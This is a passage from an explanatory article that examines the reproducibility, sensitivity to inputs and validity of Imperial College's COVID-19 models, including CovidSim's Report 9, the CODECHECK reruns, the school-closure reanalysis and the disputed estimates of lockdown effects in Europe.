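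Exact repeatability is useful even in a model that is random by design, because if tidying the code changes one digit of the output, the programmer knows at once that the edit altered something. Software teams automate this comparison and call it regression testing. Denim quoted the developers, who had admitted on 4 April that they had not had time to devise a test that would allow small variations without letting the results drift. This is the review's best point, because the developers were rewriting a 15,000-line program at the time and had no reliable way of noticing if they broke it. The repository has since gained a set of tests, though the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis warns that they use only test data and do not represent real situations.

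The accusation about averaging was also wrong. Imperial College London acknowledged in its release on the certificate that the team had used a single simulation for Report 9, not an average over several. The published figures therefore included the random variation of that run, and relying on one run goes against the advice in the documentation that Imperial later released. None of the critics quoted above seems to have noticed that the team used only one run.

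By the time of the certificate, the developers had dealt with most of the variation. Imperial College London reported that CovidSim gave the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows, and with four different compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), if the user fixed the seeds and the number of threads. Changing the number of threads can still change the output.

### What certificate 2020-010 compared

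Imperial's code repository has a folder for regenerating Report 9's results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, lists four of the report's tables that the folder covers. Eglen ran the released version of CovidSim with this material, and Imperial College London quotes his account of the steps. Two scripts from Ferguson condensed the runs' results into two summary files, which were identical to the ones Ferguson had made from the released code. Eglen then put his results into Ferguson's Excel spreadsheet and got the same summary tables.

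He also compared his numbers with the ones in Report 9, and there he found small variations, "mostly under 5%". Imperial gave three reasons for them:

1. The code had become deterministic since March.
2. The population input files were slightly different.
3. The new figures were averages of ten runs, whereas Report 9 used a single simulation.

The two comparisons tested different things. The identical files show that someone else, on another computer, could get exactly what Ferguson got from the released code. The charge of non-determinism therefore doesn't hold for this version, at least for these runs. The match is no evidence about whether the scripts or the spreadsheet were correct, because both sets of results went through the same ones, which Ferguson supplied.

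The comparison with Report 9 is more relevant to the forecast that the government saw, but the match is looser and harder to interpret. All three changes took effect together, so the final gap doesn't show how much each one contributed. In principle, the clean-up could have introduced a new mistake that moved the results by 3%, and it would have gone unnoticed among the other differences.

"Mostly" also allows for larger gaps. For the suppression scenario with thresholds of 60 and 15, Edeling and colleagues give 8,700 deaths in Report 9 and 9,500 in the newer version, about 9% more. But half a million deaths without any measures is more than fifty times either number, so a seed or rounding error is unlikely to change which scenario has more deaths. That ranking could be wrong only if the assumptions about the disease or people's behaviour were badly off, and the rerun did not test those assumptions.

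Imperial College London described the released code as a "CovidSim reimplementation", but the programmers had worked directly from Ferguson's file rather than writing new code independently. A wrong formula in the March program would therefore probably have survived the clean-up.

### The code of March

Denim had correctly complained that the public code "isn't the code Ferguson ran". Horner and Symons, two philosophers at the University of Kansas, ran into the same problem when they examined Imperial's public files between late March and late May 2020. The files had later dates than the reports they were supposed to support, and some of the published graphics did not come directly from any code in the archives. Horner and Symons concluded that an outsider could not work out which version of the program had produced which report, and they cited Eglen's statement that the public code was not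 identical to the code behind Report 9's tables.

Edeling and colleagues, outside researchers from Amsterdam, London and Poznań, later ran the original closed-source March version. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but not on a Linux machine. They did not investigate why, because Imperial no longer supported that version.

Denim had suspected that even the original program might not reproduce the numbers in Report 9, but on Azure it did. Those numbers came from a single run, so an exact match means that the program also repeated that run's random draws and was less erratic than the review suggested. The failure on Linux shows that the match depended on the environment, which is a concern for a program that had influenced national policy. Both results are still hard for others to confirm, because readers have only the cleaned-up code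 and must take the word of Edeling's group about the original. Wooldridge thinks that Imperial's apparent reluctance to release the original helped feed conspiracy theories.

### Opposite misreadings of the rerun

Denim argued that science depends on replicating results, that CovidSim's results did not repeat, and that its findings therefore "might not be real at all", as had happened with findings in psychology. But CovidSim's problem was with reproducibility, not replication as in psychology. Variation between runs of a random simulation counts against its conclusion only if it is large enough to change that conclusion, or if it is a sign of a fault that biases all the runs.

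Other parts of the review raised doubts that rerunning the code could not settle. Many formulas had no stated purpose. In one place the code appears to calculate how much each type of place contributes to R0, the value of R when nobody is immune, and it skips hotels without explanation. There may have been a good reason, but readers need it in writing to check whether the program does what its authors say. Wooldridge repeats a similar criticism, that outsiders had to search the code to find the model's assumptions.

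Imperial's press office made the opposite mistake a few weeks later, when Eglen certified Report 23, on the epidemic in US states. In *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck*, Scheuber and van Elsland wrote that the analysis "confirms the code's reproducibility and quality". They added that the team's code "continues to hold-up when subject to expert scrutiny", despite inaccurate reports in blogs and newspapers. Eglen had vouched only for reproducibility. Report 23 did not use CovidSim, the program the critics had attacked, so his certificate had no bearing on their criticisms.

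The press release for Report 9 had been more careful. It claimed that the report's key finding was reproducible and gave the three reasons for the differences. The University of Cambridge, where Eglen works, published an adapted version that added a sentence: "Eglen did not review the epidemiology that went into the Imperial model, however." Cambridge also mentioned that Imperial had not made its code public straight away, and it left out Carmack's praise. Imperial's version reported how closely the numbers matched but did not mention that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology.

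### How good the code needed to be

Wooldridge, writing seven months into the pandemic, regarded most of the complaints about the code as superficial. Missing comments, an unsuitable programming language and one enormous file reflect the programmers' habits and lower confidence in the program, but they do not show that it calculates anything incorrectly. He considered the charge of non-determinism more fundamental. Overall, he thought the criticism of the team's programming practices was perhaps justified but that later analysis "seems to have indicated" no fundamental flaw. He does not name that analysis, so his verdict is hard to check. He is right that ugly code can be correct, but it is also harder to check, so an error in it is more likely to go unnoticed.

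Horner and Symons compared Imperial's public material with a 2017 international standard for software engineering, applied as strictly as it would be to software that controls aircraft. The standard calls for documents from each phase of a project, from specification to testing and maintenance. Horner and Symons found no public specification, design document, test plan or maintenance manual. The program had about 10,000 executable statements, half of them in a single file. About half of the code scored extremely high on a common measure of complexity, which roughly counts the separate routes a run can take through a program. The program also did almost nothing to check that its inputs were plausible, so a mistyped population figure could go straight into a forecast.

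Horner and Symons cite studies suggesting that software written without such a standard typically contains at least ten times as many errors. This is a reason to expect bugs in CovidSim, and Carmack and the Edinburgh team did find some, but Horner and Symons did not claim to have found one that changed Report 9. They could assess only what Imperial had made public, and they chose not to assess the epidemiology. They wrote that Eglen's runs for the certificate "show nothing about the correctness" of the code. That is true of the equations and the programming, but the runs did rule out the possibility that the tables had little to do with the program, which outsiders could not check in March.

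Ferguson defended the code by saying there had been no time for anything better. He later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives. If so, delaying the report to tidy the software would also have led to deaths. Horner and Symons accept that their standards would cost more, but they don't accept urgency as an excuse for leaving out a specification, because the public and politicians had put so much trust in the modellers. Wooldridge would avoid having to choose between speed and rigour by building and openly testing a national pandemic model before the next outbreak, which he thinks would cost a trivial amount compared with a lockdown.

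The strict standard allows looser methods for simulators used only to help researchers explore a question, so it would not have applied to CovidSim in its early years. Horner and Symons judged from the style of the code that CovidSim descended from a program a single developer wrote in the early 2000s.

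## CovidSim tested against uncertain inputs and recorded deaths

Eglen's rerun did not show whether CovidSim's inputs were right or whether the real epidemic followed the simulated one. Two groups examined these questions. Edeling's team varied the inputs to see how much the predicted deaths changed. Four physicists at the University of Edinburgh reran the March scenarios, extended them past the first wave, and then adjusted the model until it fitted the recorded deaths.

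### Inputs, structure and scenario

Edeling and colleagues divide the uncertainty in CovidSim's predictions into parametric, structural and scenario uncertainty. Parametric uncertainty comes from not knowing the right values for the inputs, such as the number of days before an infected person becomes infectious. Structural uncertainty comes from the design of the model, which may leave out something important. CovidSim did not explicitly represent the spread of the virus in hospitals and care homes, and it did not include face masks or contact tracing. Scenario uncertainty concerns the conditions of a run, including the government's measures, the way the epidemic starts and the value of R0.

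A rerun keeps a model's inputs, structure and scenario fixed. Edeling's team varied only the inputs, then did the same under a different scenario.

CovidSim has 940 inputs, far too many to vary together. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling's group tested 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the main analysis. They gave each of the 19 a range, based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. Trying three values of each input in every combination would still have taken 3¹⁹ runs, or about 1.16 billion. The group instead started from a single run and added runs for the inputs, and combinations of inputs, for which the predicted deaths differed most from what earlier runs suggested. This took 3,000 runs per scenario on a supercomputer in Poznań.

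Both scenarios used the mix of measures closest to what Britain did, which was all of Report 9's measures except the separate distancing for over-70s. The early-trigger scenario had an R0 of 2.4 and weekly intensive-care thresholds of 60 for starting closures and distancing and 15 for stopping them. The late-trigger scenario had an R0 of 2.6 and thresholds of 400 and 300, the settings that gave the most deaths in Report 9.

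### What happened to the death toll

When the 19 inputs varied, the mean death toll for the early-trigger scenario was almost double the 9,500 that the current code gives with fixed inputs. There was also a small probability of a toll five or six times Report 9's 8,700, or roughly 44,000 to 52,000. Report 9's figure was close to the lower edge of the range that held 68% of the probability. If the remaining probability is split equally above and below that range, there was about an 84% chance of more deaths than Report 9 published.

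Some of this comes from the ranges the team chose. Report 9 assumed a delay of one day before case isolation began, and the team varied it from half a day to three and a half days. Five-sixths of that range is above Report 9's value, which probably raised the mean. The range for compliance with household quarantine had the opposite effect, since it ran from Report 9's 50% up to 90%. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, an announcement from the Dutch research institute where Edeling works, describes adjustments of up to 20%, but several of the ranges in the paper are much wider.

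In the late-trigger scenario, Report 9's figure again fell near the lower edge of the 68% range. The team used this case to show why a single number can mislead a minister. In a single run, about 50,000 people die over roughly 600 days. When uncertainty in the inputs is included, the same model under the same policy could reach 50,000 deaths in less than 200 days.

Edeling's team also ran the model with 81 combinations of its four random seeds, keeping every other input fixed. The predicted death toll varied much less than when the team changed the 19 inputs. Chance differences between runs, the subject of much of the argument in 2020, were therefore a minor source of uncertainty in this model. The team thinks the very large number of infections reduces the effect of chance, and that seeds could matter more for a disease with few cases, such as measles.

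### The amplification ratio

To compare the spread in the results with the spread in the inputs, Edeling and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ. Because it has no units, it can be averaged over inputs as different as a number of days and a proportion of people. Their amplification ratio is:

ratio = average of σ/μ over the predicted deaths ÷ average of σ/μ over the inputs

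One input is the share of ordinary community contacts that continue under social distancing. Report 9 set it at 0.25, and the team varied it uniformly from 0.15 to 0.35. The standard deviation of a uniform range is its width divided by √12, here 0.058, so the standard deviation divided by the mean (σ/μ) is 0.058/0.25, or about 0.23. The average σ/μ across all 19 inputs was 0.195. For predicted deaths, σ/μ was 0.610 in the early-trigger scenario and 0.387 in the late-trigger scenario, or 3.13 and 1.99 times the input average.

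The relative spread of the results was about three times that of the inputs. The abstract describes inputs "magnified to the outputs by up to 300%", which could easily be misread as a tripled death toll. The ratio was higher in the early-trigger scenario, which had far fewer deaths, because a long tail above a small mean gives a large relative spread.

Any model of exponential growth will show this kind of amplification, even if it is well programmed. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows 1,024-fold in 40 days, while one that doubles every five days grows 256-fold, so a 25% change in the doubling time changes the result by a factor of four.

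Edeling and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in deaths each input caused on its own. Three inputs accounted for roughly half of it in the early-trigger scenario and two-thirds in the late-trigger scenario:

- the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, and which mattered most for a short time at the start;
- the share of community contacts that continue under social distancing;
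- the delay before case isolation begins.

The last two describe how people behave under restrictions that Britain had never tried. Nobody could have measured them well in early March, and better code would not have helped. The inputs for the geography and places in the simulated network, which account for much of CovidSim's complexity, had comparatively little effect.

### Against the recorded deaths

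Both scenarios' ranges were too low to match the recorded UK deaths well, though the late-trigger scenario came closer. In both, the simulated infections rose too slowly at the start, so Edeling and colleagues concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed.

The early-trigger scenario's death toll was far too low. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the whole simulated epidemic. When the Edinburgh group fitted CovidSim to the real epidemic, it set the model to have about 15,600 deaths by 9 April 2020, almost twice as many.

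The gap between recorded deaths and the early-trigger scenario is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the government followed neither policy. It had no rule for closing schools when intensive-care cases passed 60. The comparison therefore tests the model and the assumed policy together, and a mismatch could come from either.

The team tried to separate them by estimating when Britain had actually acted. They multiplied the 1,987 new hospital admissions for 25 March by the 12% who went on to intensive care, and got a starting threshold of 238 a week. The results still did not match the recorded deaths. This estimate may contain an error, because the 1,987 is a seven-day rolling average, which is normally a figure per day. If so, the weekly threshold should have been about 1,700, and the simulated measures started much too early. The team's broader conclusion, that R0 and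 the start date needed adjusting more than the thresholds did, does not depend on this step alone, since the Edinburgh group reached a similar conclusion by another method.

CovidSim did better on R. After the first weeks, its 95% range for R ran from about 0.7 to 2.0, and the team noted that the real R in the UK had not fallen below 0.7. This is weak support for the model, because measures in these scenarios switch on when cases rise and off when they fall, which keeps R close to 1 regardless of the model's other details.

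Edeling and colleagues suggest that deaths may have exceeded the early predictions partly because CovidSim left out spread in hospitals and care homes. Varying the 19 inputs could not have shown the effect of this omission.

### School closures and the deaths that came later

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, ran the released CovidSim to reconstruct the results given to policymakers in March. They used Imperial's input files for Report 9, averaged ten runs with the original seeds, and simulated 800 days from 1 January 2020. Their epidemiological assumptions for this part were identical to Ferguson's, according to *The long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (Ackland, Rice and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the same work. The totals were essentially those in Report 9. They varied by around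 5% between runs, and the timing of the peak was uncertain by about five days.

*The effect of school closures on COVID mortality*, the accepted manuscript of the BMJ paper, then looked at an odd result already in Report 9's tables. Adding school closures to some other measures increased total deaths. The table shows the paper's figures for the UK with an R0 of 2.4. Measures began once 100 people in total had needed intensive care. Most lasted 91 days, and distancing for over-70s lasted 30 days longer.

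| Measures | Deaths in first wave | Deaths over 800 days | Peak intensive-care beds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 252,000 | 355,000 | 87,000 |
| The same, plus distancing for over-70s | 177,000 | 262,000 | 62,000 |
| The same, plus distancing for over-70s and school closures | 75,000 | 357,000 | 51,000 |
| The same, plus general distancing | 21,000 | 440,000 | 115,000 |

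When over-70s were already social distancing, closing schools more than halved simulated deaths in the first wave but added 95,000 to the final total. Closing schools added 80,000 deaths if the measures began later.

This happens because the model includes no vaccine, so the virus spreads until most people are immune, and the death toll depends mainly on who gets infected. Without school closures, there is a single wave, mostly among younger people, while the over-70s keep their distance. With closures, the first wave is small, and a second spreads among the young when schools reopen. The over-70s then stop distancing while many people are still infectious, causing a third, much deadlier wave among them.

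The team tested another explanation, that children at home would infect older relatives. They increased contact within households up to twofold and found that it made little difference.

A footnote to the accepted manuscript mentions a discrepancy between Report 9 and its code. Report 9 defines "place closure" as closing schools and universities, but the input file for the scenario with place closures and over-70s distancing leaves universities open. Rerunning that file does not reveal the discrepancy. Rice and colleagues did not say how much it changes the result, and their discussion still refers to "school and university closures".

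### Objections to the Edinburgh study

Other epidemiologists accepted the calculation but doubted that it was very relevant to real policy. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, called the scenario "specific, and probably unrealistic". The simulated government lifts its measures after about three months and lets a second wave run unchecked, whereas the real one was bringing measures back at the time. Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick added that distancing for over-70s is easy to model but very hard to achieve, because many of the most vulnerable people need care from others. He also could not tell whether the Edinburgh team had simply rerun the code or had tried to check its assumptions.

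The team answered that in the letters The BMJ published under the article. They "did not attempt to critique the model", and assumed that the government's advisory groups had done so before relying on it. They conceded that some results, such as the size and speed of the second wave, were very sensitive to what happened after the first lockdown, but they regarded the finding on school closures as robust. That seems right within the model's rules, since the finding held at every threshold they tried. But there is some reason for caution, because the results in the table depend on everyone relaxing at about the same time and no vaccine ever arriving.

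One letter was about the choice of code. The paper had stated that the original program behind Report 9 "has not been released", but the letter writer pointed out that Imperial had released it in July 2020 in answer to a freedom of information request. According to its instructions, the program would reproduce Report 9 exactly only on a 32-core Windows machine with the right network file, which may explain why Edeling's group could not match the results on Linux. The writer also objected that Rice and colleagues had cited Eglen's certificate as proof that the two programs were equivalent, although Eglen had never run the original. The team replied that using the original would not have changed any of their conclusions. That is probably true of the finding that school closures raised total deaths by about a third, since that effect is far larger than the gap between the old and new code's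 figures for the early-trigger scenario.

The paper also describes CovidSim as "stringently externally validated", again citing the certificate. Eglen compared the code's output with the results in Report 9, not with data from the epidemic, so he did not validate the model in the engineers' sense.

A later modelling study also estimated that school closures increased deaths in Britain, but by much less than CovidSim did. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* fitted a different model to data from 74 countries for 2020 to 2022, then simulated the same epidemics with schools open throughout. Closures reduced the peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74 countries. Going by the median estimates, they saved the most lives in Thailand, where deaths fell by 73%, and did worst in the United Kingdom, where deaths rose by 7%, compared with a rise of about a third in CovidSim.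 This study also relies on comparison with an epidemic that never happened, but it starts from the closures and deaths that did occur, which avoids the least realistic part of the Edinburgh scenario.

### Fitting the model after the event

Rice and colleagues also tested whether CovidSim could reproduce the real death curve, this time changing the assumptions. They used a newer set of input files, which included all four types of measure, and had the measures start in late March and last 91 days. Report 9 had set the start of its epidemic from the deaths reported up to 14 March. Rice's team instead used the 15,600 deaths by 9 April, which implies an earlier start. They tried several values of R0, and the best fit was between 3.0 and 3.5, compared with 2.4 and 2.6 in the scenarios that Edeling's team studied.

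Imperial treated this as vindication. Scheuber and van Elsland's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* quoted a spokesperson who called the March modelling "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions", and Graeme Ackland, one of the Edinburgh authors, who wrote that the model had proved "remarkably accurate".

The fit shows only that CovidSim's equations can produce a curve like Britain's, which was not guaranteed. The team chose R0 and the starting point after seeing the deaths, and acknowledged that changing other inputs could also have fitted the data. Their preprint, which assumed about 10,000 deaths by the same date in April, had put the best R0 at 3.5. A model with hundreds of adjustable inputs should be able to follow one smooth curve, so a good fit is not strong evidence that it will predict the next one. A better test is to set the inputs using data up to one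 date and predict what happens after it. The preprint predicted a second wave if the government lifted all its measures, and infections did rise again that autumn, but most epidemic models would have predicted one when so few people were immune.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions. Recorded deaths can show that a forecast was wrong, but they count against a scenario only if its conditions were met.

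Report 9 modelled a set of scenarios. *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities* gives its ranges for Great Britain as 410,000 to 550,000 deaths if nothing was done and 5,600 to 48,000 with the full set of measures. People soon confused the two scenarios. In late March 2020 the Daily Wire, an American news site, reported that the lead author had drastically revised his model. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, called this false and quoted the modellers' clarification that they still expected up to about 500,000 deaths without the interventions. The Spectator's *The ten worst Covid data failures* later listed the 500,000 among overstated death tolls, even though the same sentence includes the condition "if no action was taken at all". The government did act, so the recorded deaths cannot show that this number was too high.

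The report's wording could easily lead a hurried reader to mistake its death estimates for forecasts. According to *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, it said "we would predict" 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic and "we predict" about 250,000 with mitigation.

Edeling and colleagues defend the report on this point, writing that it never claimed its inputs would match the deaths of the coming months. Its purpose was to compare policies, and a comparison can be sound even when each total is inaccurate, because a wrong latent period or death rate affects every policy being compared.

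This defence works well for the thresholds, which a government can choose. It works less well for R0 and the date the epidemic began, because governments don't choose those and the accuracy of Report 9's numbers depended on its estimates of them. Rice and colleagues say that the lack of better values in early March was not a failure of the model. That is fair to the modellers, who had very little data, but an official who planned hospital beds around the early-trigger scenario would still have had too few.

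Neither study undermines the warning about doing nothing. Neither team varied the inputs for that case, but the warning hardly needs a simulation. If a disease kills 1% of those infected and, say, four-fifths of a population of 70 million catch it, 560,000 people will die. The Edinburgh team said it should not have taken a supercomputer to see this.

CovidSim's predictions of low death tolls under the full set of measures did worst in these tests. Plausible changes to the inputs roughly doubled one of them, and actual deaths had passed the original figure by early April.

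The ranking of policies is harder to judge. Edeling's team used the same four measures in both scenarios, so they did not test whether uncertain inputs would change which policy came out best. In the Edinburgh table, the ranking depends on the period counted, with general distancing giving the fewest deaths in the first wave and the most over 800 days. Roland Salmon, one of the BMJ's correspondents, pointed out that the Imperial and Edinburgh teams had drawn different policy conclusions from basically the same data and code. Report 9 had concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, while the Edinburgh paper emphasised protecting the old.

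The size of the error in the March inputs is also still disputed. Rice and colleagues thought cases in early March might have been doubling about every three days. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts the doubling time in mid-March between 3.7 and 4.2 days and describes this as within the range Report 9 explored. Cases grow about fivefold in a week if they double every three days, and about 3.4-fold if they double every four. If the slower estimate is right, more of the shortfall in predicted deaths came from the assumed start date and the timing of the measures, and less from the assumed speed of spread.

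## A certified study of European lockdowns whose conclusion was disputed

CovidSim projected deaths from assumptions about the virus. Another team at Imperial College London built a separate model that worked backwards, inferring infections from the deaths countries had already recorded. Seth Flaxman, Samir Bhatt and colleagues published it in Nature in June 2020 as *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They estimated that government measures in 11 countries had averted about 3.1 million deaths by early May, and concluded that lockdown had the largest effect, cutting transmission by about 81%.

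Stephen Eglen reran the code within a week and certified it. Before the end of the year, two groups of critics who had also worked with the team's models argued that the data could not support the claim about lockdown.

### Working back from deaths to infections

Few people could get a test in March 2020, so case counts from that time say little about how many people were infected. Deaths are a better record. The model links them to government measures through the reproduction number, R. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, restate the formula for R. With their symbols slightly simplified, it is, for each country *m* and day *t*:

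R(*t*, *m*) = R0(*m*) × exp(−α1·I1 − α2·I2 − … − α6·I6 − β(*m*)·J)

Each I is a switch, equal to 0 before a measure starts and 1 afterwards. Five of the switches stand for self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, lockdown, and advice on social distancing. The sixth stands for government intervention in general. Each α is the strength of a measure and is the same in all 11 countries. An α of 0.69 halves R, and two such measures together cut it to a quarter. R0, the starting value of R, differs between countries, as does β, an extra effect that switches on (through J) with the last measure a country introduced.

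*Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2020) describes the next steps, which turn R into infections and then deaths. Today's new infections equal R times a weighted sum of earlier infections, reduced slightly as fewer people remain to catch the disease. The weights are based on an assumed average of 6.5 days between one person's infection and the next person's. A small fixed share of infected people die, on average about 23 days after infection, though this time varies widely.

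A program searches for values of R0, α and β that make the calculated deaths resemble the recorded ones up to 4 May 2020. The search is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each unknown. The data narrow that range to a 95% credible interval for each unknown, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

The team estimated the deaths averted by comparing the fitted model with a version in which no government had acted. The fitted model gives about 130,000 deaths across the 11 countries, and the version without government action gives about 3.2 million.

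Two of the team's choices matter for the later dispute. First, R can change only on a day when a government acted, and it changes all at once. If people began to stay at home on their own, the model can only attribute the effect to one of the measures. Second, as Wood points out, the prior on the measures favours a few large steps over many small ones.

### Certificate 2020-011

Eglen checked the code on 13 June 2020, according to *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020). The study's team had supplied all the R code for the main analysis, along with a container that packaged the software the code needs. The container ran the team's basic model instead of the analysis for *Nature*, so Eglen ran the right script directly on his workstation. The run took six hours instead of the expected three because one of the program's random searches was slow.

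He regenerated 16 output files, which cover the paper's main figures and tables. The repository lacked the code for Extended Data Figure 5, and he reported that a column was missing from a supplementary table. He compared his results with the early version that Nature had put online on 8 June, not the final article.

The authors had not fixed the random seed, so the numbers should not have matched exactly. Eglen still got the published result of 3.1 million deaths averted, with an interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million, because the table rounds to two significant figures. This is slightly better evidence than an identical rerun with a fixed seed, because the estimate came out the same with new random draws. He found "very good agreement" overall, but again gave no tolerance.

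On the first of the five questions, this is a better result than the one for CovidSim's Report 9. Eglen ran the code the authors had released for the paper, nearly all of it worked, and it reproduced the key number. The certificate includes CODECHECK's usual notice that nobody has checked whether the analysis is correct.

### Two measures that start together

Suppose a country bans public events and locks down on the same day, and R falls from 3 to 0.75. The lockdown alone may have cut R by 75% (3 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.75), the ban alone may have done so (3 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.75), or each may have halved R (3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). All three explanations give the same number of infections on every day and therefore the same deaths, so no amount of death data from this country can show which is right.

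Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Here the combined effect of the two measures is identifiable, but their separate effects are not. A Bayesian program will still print an estimate for each, but the prior determines how the combined effect is divided between them. A prior that favours a few large steps will tend to attribute nearly all of that effect to one measure.

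The effects of measures introduced a few days apart may be identifiable in principle but not in practice. If the ban comes three days before the lockdown, infections turn down on one date or the other, and deaths follow about three weeks later. But a researcher can only work out which date it was by knowing that delay to within a couple of days. Wood lists three early estimates of the average time from first symptoms to death, each based on 41 patients or fewer: 17.8, 20 and 20.2 days. Flaxman's team used the shortest. A delay two days longer would put the downturn two days earlier, closer to the ban.

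Data from a second country can separate the effects of the ban and the lockdown. For example, R might fall from 3 to 0.9, a cut of 70%, in a country that bans events but never locks down. If a ban works equally well everywhere, it also multiplied R by 0.3 in the first country. The lockdown there then accounts only for the remaining factor of 0.25/0.3, or 0.83, a cut of 17%.

But the modeller may assume that the ban had a special effect in the second country. The ban can then have had no effect in the first country, and the lockdown's effect goes back up to 75%. Both versions fit both countries perfectly, so whether lockdown cut transmission by 17% or by 75% depends entirely on an assumption about the ban. Rerunning either version would reproduce that version's estimate every time.

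The number of deaths averted in the first country is the same in both versions, because R falls to 0.75 in both. The Nature paper's estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted is also for all the measures together, and it depends much less than the 81% does on how the model divides the effect among them.

### Sweden

Of the 11 countries, only Sweden did not lock down, so it corresponds to the second country. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), most of them at Swedish universities, sent their objection, *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, to Nature on 15 June, two days after Eglen's check. They reran the released code, as Eglen had, got the published picture for Sweden, and then examined what it implied.

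In the fitted model, the ban on public events cut R by 71% in Sweden (59–81%) but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries. The β term made this possible because it gave an extra country-specific effect to each country's last measure, which in Sweden was the ban. In the team's March preprint, the extra effect applied to lockdown instead. When Soltesz and colleagues put that version back into the code, the model's structure stayed the same for the ten countries where lockdown came last, but Sweden lost its extra term and the estimates shifted markedly.

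They found it suspicious that lockdown should work so well in exactly the ten countries that used it, while an events ban worked nearly as well in the one that did not. Their alternative explanation was that the model gives most of the credit to whichever measure came last. To test this they ran the code for Sweden three times with slightly different definitions:

- With schools closing on 18 March and the ban starting on 29 March, when Sweden limited gatherings to 50 people, the ban came last.
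- With the ban moved back to 12 March, when the limit was 500, the school closure came last.
- With the ban on 12 March and no school closure at all, advice on social distancing came last.

In each run, the last measure accounted for most of the fall in R. All three definitions are defensible. Sweden moved upper secondary schools and universities online but kept schools for younger children open, so it is debatable whether it closed schools. Different versions of Flaxman's own code had used each of the two dates for the ban.

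Soltesz and colleagues accept that the measures together slowed the epidemic. But they argue that the team presented precise estimates for individual measures that the data could not support, an error they call "mistaking assumptions for conclusions". They add that nobody could have used the model to decide what to do next, because during an epidemic nobody knows whether the latest measure will be the last.

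They also noticed that the paper and the code did not match, although the notes with the code described it as exactly what the team had used for the article. One published figure showed self-isolation as Spain's last measure, on 17 March, whereas the code dated it to 14 March. Eglen's certificate does not mention this three-day difference, which is easy to overlook on a chart. But the model treats the last measure differently from the others, and three days can be enough to change which measure is last.

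### The reply from Flaxman's team

Nature printed a reply from Flaxman, Bhatt and four co-authors directly after the comment. They conceded that Sweden needs a large country-specific effect and that their paper could have made this clearer. They also agreed that data from a single country cannot separate the measures. In the UK, lockdown and the events ban began on the same day. When the team fitted each country separately, the estimated effects of these two measures had a correlation of −0.59. In the version Soltesz and colleagues preferred, it was −0.67. A higher estimate for one measure goes with a lower estimate for the other, as in the invented example.

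But they wrote that their aim was to find what worked in most countries, not to explain each one. They offered three further analyses to support the finding on lockdown.

The team refitted the models with one country left out at a time. The results of the critics' version depended heavily on whether Sweden was included. The published version, and a newer one that lets every measure's effect vary between countries, gave much the same answer whichever country was left out, which the team took as a sign of robustness. For the published version, this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because that model explains Sweden's fall in R with a term that applies only to Sweden. The Swedish data therefore have little influence on the other estimates, and removing them would change little even if the model were wrong.

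They also calculated the probability that lockdown was the most effective measure. It was 76% in the critics' version, 96% when they averaged the separate country fits, and 100% in both versions that allow countries to differ. Every version favours lockdown, which is the team's best point, but the choice of version still matters a great deal, because the result ranges from near certainty to about a one-in-four chance that another measure was more effective.

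Finally, they tested the published model on simulated epidemics in which they had set the effect of each measure. They kept the real dates of the measures in all 11 countries, but had one measure cut R by about 59% and the others by about 5% each. They also added a hidden influence at a random time to represent people changing their behaviour unprompted. With 20 simulations for each setting, the model recovered the right effects.

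This tests the method itself, which Eglen's rerun did not attempt, and a program that always credited the last measure would have failed. But the invented epidemics followed most of the model's own rules, including its delay from infection to death. The published results also cover only the cases where lockdown, school closure or self-isolation was the strong measure. They include no case where it was the events ban, which started on the same day as lockdown in the UK and is the measure in dispute for Sweden. The team acknowledged that finding a strong effect where one exists does not rule out other explanations for the real data.

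### A second Imperial model with a different answer

Chin and colleagues compared the lockdown paper's model with another that the same Imperial group had used for the United States. In that second model, R rises and falls with how much people move around, as measured by Google's mobile phone data, plus a weekly adjustment for everything else. The model leaves out government measures, so a reader judges a lockdown by how high R already was on the day it started.

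The two models' fits to daily deaths in the same 11 countries up to 5 May looked similar, but their estimates of how R changed over time were very different. The table shows five of the ten countries that locked down.

| Country | R the day before lockdown, measures model | R at lockdown, measures model | R at lockdown, mobility model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 (0.28–1.05) |
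| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 (0.75–1.60) |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 (0.86–1.76) |
| France | 4.06 | 0.71 | 1.69 (1.16–2.39) |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 (3.47–6.45) |

In the mobility model, R was already below 1 at lockdown in four of the ten countries and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. In most countries people had started moving around less before the lockdown. The mobility model also scored better on standard measures of fit that penalise complexity (5,627 against 5,658 on one of them, where lower is better).

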